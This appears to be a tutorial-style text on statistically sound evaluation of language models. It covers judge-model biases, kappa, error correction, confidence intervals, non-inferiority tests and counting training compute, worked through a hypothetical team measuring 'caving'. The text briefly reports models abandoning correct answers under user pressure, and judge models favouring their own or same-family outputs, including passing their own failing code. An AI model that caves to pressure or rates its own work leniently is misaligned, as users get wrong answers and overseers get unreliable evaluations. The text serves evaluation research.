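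The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a reversal as a tie. This loses little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same after the swap matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs, compared with 47–51% for verdicts that changed. Zarei and colleagues also reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65% by letting judges answer "equal" and making them consider each criterion separately.

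Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In the summary experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but 57% when the researchers kept all the summaries to a similar length. Longer answers can be better, so Soumik tested padding and substance separately. When the longer answer only added padding, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer it, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Formatting had a larger effect. Two people preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose 57% of the time on average, but four of the five judges did so 73–97% of the time.

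A judge can also give a wrong answer credit because it sounds confident, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). This matters for caving, because a model may sound very sure when it explains why it is withdrawing a correct answer. Showing the judge the reference answer helps, but the reference has to be complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that rely only on a reference reject correct answers that it omits.

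### Judges that favour their own family

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people gave them, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but they had too little data to tell whether this was bias. A judge may rank its own answers first because they are better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 2.94 positions. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also put it first, so the difference was only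 0.97 positions. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study does not show whose rankings were right.

Judge models' preference for their own answers can extend to answers from other models in the same family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge was given its own answers, but each of four model families gained 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support from a judge in the same family. One likely reason is that text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families for this effect and found it in none of them.

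Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found less self-preference bias with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons, but about as much as with single scores. On HealthBench, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points.

The team's two models come from one developer, so a judge from the same family might favour them equally. But if recipe B saves computation by training on text that the judge generated, the judge may favour only B. The team should choose a judge unrelated to either recipe.

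### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues did the most to make judge models respectable by finding that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of comparisons, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures exclude ties and comparisons on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement also fell to about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality, as they usually are when a team is choosing between two recipes.

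Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Suppose that A's model really caves in 11.25% of conversations. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 88.75% of the time and be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and people would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For the judge that never flags anything, chance agreement equals actual agreement, 88.75%, so kappa is 0. Suppose the team's judge flags 14% of conversations and agrees with people on 93.9%. Chance agreement is then 0.1125 × 0.14 + 0.8875 × 0.86, or 77.9%, and kappa is 0.72. On the conventional scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "almost perfect".

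Recent judge models often agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests assistants for undesirable behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between judge and people and 0.76 between people. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), on AI-written survey articles, the figures are 0.65 and 0.70. The study closest to the team's case is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which is about sycophancy. GPT-4o's verdicts on 235 answers there had kappas of 0.81 and 0.73 with two raters. Soumik's best configuration did worse on general chat, with a kappa of 0.549 and 71% raw agreement. It cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and a model 15 times as expensive did no better.

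A judge model that does well on one task won't necessarily do well on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge whose kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the medical concepts it was checking had been altered. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of Korean neologisms, candidate judges were 96–97% accurate on pairs with known answers, but the chosen judge agreed with a person on only 81% of real outputs. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria even within a single rubric, which was for responses to users showing signs of psychosis. On that rubric, a majority vote of three judges (0.74) did no better than the best single judge (0.75).

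Kappa can be very low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly every item belongs to one category. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they labelled almost every item as correct. It is safer to report the full table of judge verdicts against human labels.

Even a judge with high agreement can put two models in the wrong order. A judge with 94% agreement is wrong on 6% of answers. If those errors are all false alarms on one model and all missed cases on the other, the measured gap between the models shifts by 12 points. Pombal and colleagues give an example from programming, where tests could establish which code worked. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass failing code if it had written the code itself.

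*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that judge models can reverse the ranking of two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judge models rated Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate than Qwen, because they were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

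### Correcting the judge's rate

To correct for a judge's mistakes, the team needs to know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly caved answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of the other answers that it leaves unflagged.

The team randomly samples 200 conversations from each model in which the model's first answer was right. Three people independently label all 400 without seeing the recipe or the judge's verdict, and the majority decides. Suppose the models caved in 60 of the conversations, and the judge flagged 51 of those (a sensitivity of 0.85) and left 323 of the other 340 unflagged (a specificity of 0.95). Real judges can be about this accurate. The figures in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) give a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97 for a judge of legal answers.

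The rate q that the judge reports is made up of the real cases it catches and its false alarms. If p is the true rate, then

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

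Over the whole test, the judge flags caving in 14% of A's answers and 18% of B's. The corrected rate for A is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.09 ÷ 0.80, or 11.25%. For B it is 0.13 ÷ 0.80, or 16.25%. Both flagged rates were too high because caving is rare enough that false alarms outnumber missed cases. The correction also widens the gap between A and B from 4 points to 5.

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap is 0.80 times the true gap. B fails the team's 3-point rule with or without the correction. But if the measured gap had been 2.6 points, B would have passed without the correction, even though the corrected gap would have been 3.25 points.

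### When the correction fails

The calculation assumed that the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose instead that its specificity is 0.95 on A's answers but only 0.91 on B's, perhaps because B's model apologises at length before repeating the correct answer. B's corrected rate is then 0.09 ÷ 0.76, or 11.8%, so the gap shrinks to 0.6 points and B passes. A difference in specificity of this size could easily go unnoticed, because the labelled sample has only about 170 answers from each model in which the model did not cave.

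The team can instead estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, but this makes the estimated gap much less precise. Ignoring the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions, the 5-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points if the judge has the same error rates on both models. Estimating the rates separately, from 200 labels per model, raises the margin to about 5.9 points. The human labels alone, without the judge, would give a margin of 6.7 points. Most of the precision that the judge seems to add therefore comes from assuming that its error rates are the same for both models.

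Fiedler's results show that assuming a judge has the same error rates for both models can produce large errors. In the biology comparison, correcting with shared error rates changed one judge's estimate of the difference from −12.7 points to −33.0, when the true difference was +4.8. On mathematics questions, where the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, the same correction produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were practically equal. He recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim if these rates look poor or unequal.

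The formula is also unreliable when the judge is hardly better than chance, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates are greatly magnified. It cannot recover the true failure rate if the judge misses every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge flagged no failures. Many true failure rates are compatible with that result, and only human labels could narrow the range.

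### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. It takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the labelled ones. Because it uses differences in scores, it also works for marks out of ten. The judge's errors can differ between two models, as long as each model has its own random sample of labelled answers.

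Suppose people found caving in 24 of A's 200 labelled conversations (12%), and the judge flagged 29 of the same 200 (14.5%). The judge's rate was 2.5 points too high, so the estimate for A is 14% − 2.5 points, or 11.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how far to trust the judge:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's labels. The evaluator picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For A, λ is about 0.66, which gives 12% + 0.66 × (14% − 14.5%), or 11.7%. If people found caving in 36 of B's 200 conversations and the judge flagged 39, the same method gives 16.9% for B. The gap of 5.2 points has a margin of about 4.4, which is narrower than the 5.9 from separate corrections but still too wide to establish that the true gap exceeds 3.

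PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests. It estimated the mathematics gap at near zero and got the direction right in biology, although it put that gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled answers come from an older set with a different true rate, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if the judge's error rates are unchanged. That would matter to a company that reused one set of labels for every new model. The hypothetical team labels the answers it is scoring, so it has little reason to make the riskier assumption that the judge's error rates are unchanged.

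### What disagreement between raters can reveal

All these methods treat the majority human label as the truth. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and adding more raters will average it out. But raters may also disagree because the item or the rubric allows more than one reasonable reading.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The first gave almost no credit because the answer did not cite the decisive section of the law. The second thought the answer's sound reasoning implied the section. Three judge models gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, a mark no examiner would have given. Someone has to decide whether an answer should lose most of its marks for a missing citation and write that into the rubric, because adding more examiners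 would not settle the disagreement.

Agreement among judge models cannot replace that decision. In *NormasTCU* (2026), which assessed the relevance of search results, judge models agreed with one another (kappas of 0.63 to 0.91) more than people agreed with one another (0.55 to 0.73), but agreement between models and people was mostly between 0.41 and 0.60. The models also scored more generously than the people, so their consensus partly reflected a shared bias.

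Where several ratings are defensible, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's. The invented team can use a simpler method, keeping all three labels for each conversation and calculating the caving rate twice, once counting an answer as caved if any rater says so and once only if all three do. The answers counted as caved only under the first rule are mostly hedged ones, like the reply about Sydney and Canberra. If B's model produces many more of these than A's, users will notice the difference even if it doesn't show in the majority labels.

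## Choosing the number of items and runs, and comparing two models

The corrected caving rates, 11.25% for recipe A and 16.25% for recipe B, come from one set of questions and one conversation per question. An equally good set of questions would have given somewhat different rates. The hypothetical team needs to know how different before it draws any conclusion from the 5-percentage-point gap.

### The standard error of a pass rate

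Suppose a model has a probability p of passing a question drawn at random from some large pool. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average score is p. A single score is then 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

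standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The judge flagged caving in 14% of A's answers. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. Measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.8% to 16.2%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

The "true rate" is the rate over all the questions a test could have included. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early statement of these methods for language models, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. When the questions are a convenience sample, it is unclear what that population is.

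Using 1.96 also relies on measured rates following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right on a small test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which in that case runs from 84% to 100%. For A's 14% on 1,000 questions, the Wilson interval is 12.0% to 16.3%. The choice of interval hardly matters at that size, but it would if the team reported caving separately for 30 subjects with about 33 questions each.

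### These questions, or all questions like them

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two things a score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

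The choice of questions adds error to generalized accuracy but not to benchmark accuracy, which is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently next time. If a model always gave the same answers, one run would establish its benchmark accuracy exactly but leave its generalized accuracy uncertain. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The team needs generalized accuracy because its users will not ask exactly the 1,000 questions in the benchmark.

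Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a kind of regression common in other fields. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Give each language model an ability and each question a difficulty. Ability minus difficulty is the log-odds of a correct answer, meaning the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with an ability of 1 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time, one of difficulty 1 half the time, and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time.
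2. Treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose spread the data will determine.
3. Find the abilities, difficulties and spread that best fit the answers the models actually gave.
4. Average each model's predicted chance of success over the whole bell curve, including difficulties that no question on the test happened to have. This average is the estimate of generalized accuracy.

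They applied this to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). The estimates were close to the simple averages, and in many cases the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as the bell curve, that evaluators can only partly check.

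The fitted difficulties are useful in themselves. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' results were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question but varied more between questions. An evaluator with a larger budget should therefore favour new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the logic task.

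### Questions that come in groups

All of this assumes the questions are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

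The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is a simple formula for planning. m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the team's experts wrote the 1,000 questions as 200 groups of five, with one topic per group, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.4, so the test is as informative as 1,000 ÷ 1.4, or about 714, independent questions.

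The loss can be much larger when questions are near copies of each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

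A test with very few groups contains too little information to estimate ρ, so Qiu estimates it from earlier results on other models. For SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict how much a typical new score would vary if the tasks came from only two, four or eight software projects, and the predictions were usually within a few percent. The team could estimate ρ from its own past models in the same way.

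### Comparing two models on the same questions

The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances. The flagged rates have standard errors of 1.1 points for A and 1.2 for B, so the gap between them has a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.2²), or 1.6 points. Correcting for the judge's mistakes divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.80, which gives a gap of 5 points with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% interval of about 1 to 9. With only 200 questions per recipe, the interval would be 5 plus or minus 9.

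But the two sets of scores are not independent. The team compares the models on the same 1,000 questions, which both of them first answered correctly, and some of these invite caving more than others do. Subtracting B's result from A's on each question removes much of this shared variation. If r is the correlation between the two models' results, then

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

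With r = 0.5, the corrected gap has a standard error of 1.45 points, and the interval narrows to about 2.2 to 7.8. This only requires keeping the result for every question.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 if the two scores have equal standard errors. But all his data come from tests of correctness, so the team should calculate the correlation from its own caving results.

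Counting disagreements is another way to make the same comparison. With these rates and this correlation, the judge flags both models on about 92 questions, only A on 48 and only B on 88. If the models were equally prone to caving, each of the 136 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 88 to 48 would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. This is McNemar's test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether a more efficient way of running a model has damaged it. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, with accuracy near 50% and disagreement on 10% of questions.

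All the intervals above ignore the error in the judge's estimated accuracy. That matters little if the judge is equally accurate on both models, but estimating its accuracy separately for each would widen the margin of error from 2.8 points to about 6.5, and the data would no longer show that B is worse. Adding questions won't solve this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding judges reduces the effect of a judge's tendency to favour particular systems.

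### Running each question more than once

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may respond differently to the same pressure from a user in two identical conversations. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. Many published improvements are no larger than this variation.

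Wang calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Averaging K runs of each question divides the variance from prediction noise by K but does not change data noise. He found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeating runs can help a great deal. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

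Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the team's paired comparison is prediction noise. Running each question five times would cut the margin of error from 2.8 points to 1.9. About 2,140 questions run once each would give the same precision with fewer than half as many conversations, because adding questions reduces both prediction noise and the noise from sampling questions. Repetition is the better choice only if writing and auditing a question costs much more than running it, as it may when experts write the questions. If the team does repeat questions, it should average the runs of each one before calculating a standard error. Treating 5,000 answers to 1,000 questions as independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

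Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. Miller advises against lowering it to remove that randomness, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction noise into data noise, which repeated runs can't reduce. It also doesn't make results fully repeatable. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at temperature zero.

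Running the two models more times does not account for variation from training, which involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same recipe can produce different models. Wang compared models that differed only in these choices. On one benchmark, statistically significant differences between their scores were more common than expected by chance, and on another they were less common. The interval of 2.2 to 7.8 therefore applies only to the two models the team tested. To make the same claim about the recipes, the team would have to train several models with each.

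### Worse, or too much worse?

The paired interval excludes zero, so if the judge is equally accurate on both models, the data show that B's model caves more than A's. But the team's rule tests whether the increase is at most 3 percentage points.

Medical researchers call this a question of non-inferiority. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is "not unacceptably worse" than the one in use, which may be worth knowing if the new one has fewer side effects. The researchers choose a margin in advance, and the trial has to show that the new treatment is worse by no more than that margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies the idea to computing and defines an efficiency gain as a non-inferior outcome combined with demonstrably lower use of some resource, which is also the form of the team's rule.

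Lower is better for caving, so B is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval for the gap is below 3 points. The possible results are as follows.

| 95% interval for B's caving rate minus A's | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 0 | B caves less than A |
| Includes 0, with its upper end below 3 | B is within the margin; either model may cave less |
| Entirely between 0 and 3 | B caves more than A, but is within the margin |
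| Includes both 0 and 3 | Neither that B is worse nor that it is within the margin |
| Above 0, with its upper end at 3 or more | B caves more than A, and may exceed the margin |

The paired interval of 2.2 to 7.8 belongs in the last row. It shows that B differs from A, but not that B is within the 3-point margin. It doesn't quite show that the gap exceeds the margin either, since a true gap of 2.5 points would also fit the data. Because the rule puts the burden of proof on the new recipe, the team keeps A unless it gathers better evidence.

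With 200 questions and no pairing, the interval of −4 to 14 would have been in the fourth row. A careless team might then have reported "no significant difference" and switched. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against inferring from such a result that the models are equivalent, because a test with too few items can also give a non-significant result. The mistake seems common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had a margin stated in advance.

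A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did measurably better in one language, but by less than 5 points, which is within the declared equivalence margin of 10. Such a conclusion depends on the choice of margin. *PRISM* (2026) rightly labels an equivalence test exploratory because it introduced the 7-point margin after the results were known.

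Schumi and Wittes describe two further problems. The first is that sloppy work makes non-inferiority easier to show, because errors that mix up the groups make them look alike. If a configuration mistake sent all the team's questions to A's model, B would pass easily. The team can guard against this by including a third model known to cave more and checking that the test detects the difference. The second problem is gradual decline. Four successive recipes, each 2.5 points worse than the last, could all pass, leaving the fourth 10 points worse than the original, so the team should also compare each new recipe with the original.

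### How many questions the team needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting what it is looking for. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. To show non-inferiority with that power and a 95% interval, the number of questions has to be about

n = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one question ÷ (margin − true gap)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. With A's caving rate, a correlation of 0.5 and the same judge, the variance is about 0.19. If B is really no worse than A, the team needs about 1,600 questions. With 1,000, an equally good B would pass only 59% of the time. If B is really 1 point worse, the team needs about 3,800 questions, and if it is 2 points worse, about 15,500. If the true gap is 5 points, more questions will only confirm that B fails.

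A smaller margin also requires more questions. For compressed models on the MMLU knowledge test, Singh calculates that showing equivalence takes 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point, assuming no true difference. These numbers depend on how often the two models disagree, not directly on how hard the test is. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K questions, yet on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, a margin of 2 points would require 2,730 questions.

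### What to hold equal

The settings of a run can also cause systematic error. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the effects of fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method shrink only when an evaluator averages over different choices. Some of these effects are large. Singh raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from its output. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

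The team gives both models the same standing instructions, tools, wording of the objection, temperature, computing resources and reasoning budget (the limit on how much a model may write for itself before it answers). If the two models will have different reasoning budgets in the product, the team runs a second comparison with those budgets.

Both models must have the same number of attempts at each task, because a model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time. The team repeats a conversation if the software crashes, but never because the answer was bad. It also records any questions it could not run. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

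Effort spent on elicitation is harder to equalise. Elicitation means improving a model's prompts, tools and settings to draw out what it can do. If the team has spent months adjusting its prompts to models from recipe A, using the same prompts for B may make B look worse than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments, says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how far to standardise prompts depends on the purpose. To compare the two models at their best, the team could tune the prompts for each separately, with the same number of hours and trial runs. The questions used for tuning should be different from those in the final test. The guide calls failing to keep them separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

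The caving test, by contrast, measures what a model tends to do rather than the best it can do, so the team uses the instructions it intends to deploy. A prompt tuned to prevent caving would make the result irrelevant to users unless the product also used that prompt.

### Several comparisons at once

If a team compared two identical models on 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this procedure to a set of primary tests and labels the others exploratory.

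The team doesn't need this correction because B must pass both the compute test and the caving test, and adding a second requirement can't make a bad recipe more likely to pass. The team would need a correction if passing any one of several tests were enough, or if it tried many variants of B and kept the best.

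## Measuring training efficiency

The team's rule limits caving and also requires recipe B to save at least 20% of the training compute. Efficiency is always relative to a target and a resource, so the team has to choose both before a 20% saving is well defined. It also has to decide what to count toward the recipe's resource use, which in this case can change the saving from 35% to 6%.

### Choosing the target

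Most comparisons of pre-training methods use loss on unseen text. The evaluator takes text that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of 10%. Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly during training, so it can reveal small differences. But two losses are comparable only if both are measured on the same text and both models divide that text into tokens the same way. Evaluators can compare models that divide text differently by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

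A benchmark score is closer to what users care about, but noisier. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies) of models with 1 billion parameters. Small models may also do no better than chance on a hard benchmark, which makes it useless for comparing them.

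The score after post-training is closest to what the team wants to know. It also takes the most resources to measure, because every comparison needs a post-trained model. The result depends partly on post-training methods, which someone may have tuned to recipe A. The team uses loss for the compute half of its rule and tests caving on the post-trained models.

### Choosing and counting the resource

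| Resource | Useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (additions and multiplications) | Comparing methods whatever the hardware | Time the chips spend idle or moving data |
| Training tokens | Comparing methods on one model | Extra work per token, and the cost of producing the text |
| Hours on fixed hardware | Checking that a saving on paper survives in practice | Whether the result holds on other hardware |
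| Energy | Estimating electricity bills and emissions | The cost of buying the chips |
| Money | Planning a budget | Whether a price fell because of the method or the market |

The ranking of two training methods can depend on the resource being measured. For example, a method that trains on the same scarce text many times may need fewer distinct tokens but more hours of training.

Money is the hardest measure of training efficiency to interpret. Willison (2026) quoted figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 benchmarks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000. Karpathy used eight newer chips for about three hours and paid about $73, roughly 600 times less. But the older chips cost $8 an hour each and the newer ones about $3, so cheaper rental accounts for a factor of about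 2.7. Faster chips and better methods together account for the remaining factor of about 220, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two.

The team's rule is about operations. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use the standard estimate:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, a model performs about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. Recipe A trains 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, so it needs about 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²², operations. Generating text with a finished model takes only about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

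The formula leaves out some of the extra computation that long documents require. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the evaluator should count only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out how busy the chips are. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, recipe A takes about 33,000 chip-hours. A recipe that needs 35% fewer operations but keeps the chips less busy, at 300 trillion a second, would take about 29,000 chip-hours, only 13% less.

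### Reading a saving off two curves

As a model trains on more text, its loss falls quickly at first and then flattens towards a floor. Researchers call the fitted relation a scaling curve. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, use such a curve to measure how much faster a new method is than an old one:

1. Train a model of fixed size with the old method on several different amounts of text, and record the final loss of each run.
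2. Fit a curve of the form loss = floor + a × tokens^(−b), where the data determine the floor, a and b.
3. Train the same model with the new method and record its loss.
4. Use the curve to find how many tokens the old method would need to reach that loss, and divide by the number the new method used.

Suppose the fitted loss curve for recipe A is 2.00 + 0.30 × D^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens in trillions. At 1 trillion tokens, A's loss is 2.30. Recipe B reaches the same loss with 0.65 trillion tokens, which is a saving of 35% and a speedup of 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54. Papers often report the speedup instead of the saving. A speedup of 2 saves 50% of the tokens, a speedup of 1.4 saves 29%, and a speedup of 1.1 saves 9%.

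Because the curve is so flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in tokens. If the fitted curve is off by 0.01 at this point, B's true saving could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%. The team should repeat some runs with different random seeds and report the saving with an interval, as it does for the caving rate.

Every point on the curve should come from a finished run. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, and the loss then drops. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two methods could cross several times during this phase, so a method that led halfway through could finish behind. Magnusson and colleagues, by contrast, found that unfinished runs were as useful for choosing training data as finished runs that used the same amount of compute. This is probably because all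 their runs of a given size lowered the learning rate in the same way.

### Charging recipe B for its data

Recipe B's training run takes 6 × 8 billion × 0.65 trillion, or 3.12 × 10²², operations, which is 35% fewer than A's. But a 70-billion-parameter model generated 100 billion of its training tokens for this purpose, which took another 2 × 70 billion × 100 billion, or 1.4 × 10²², operations. The total for B is therefore 4.52 × 10²² operations, only 6% fewer than A's.

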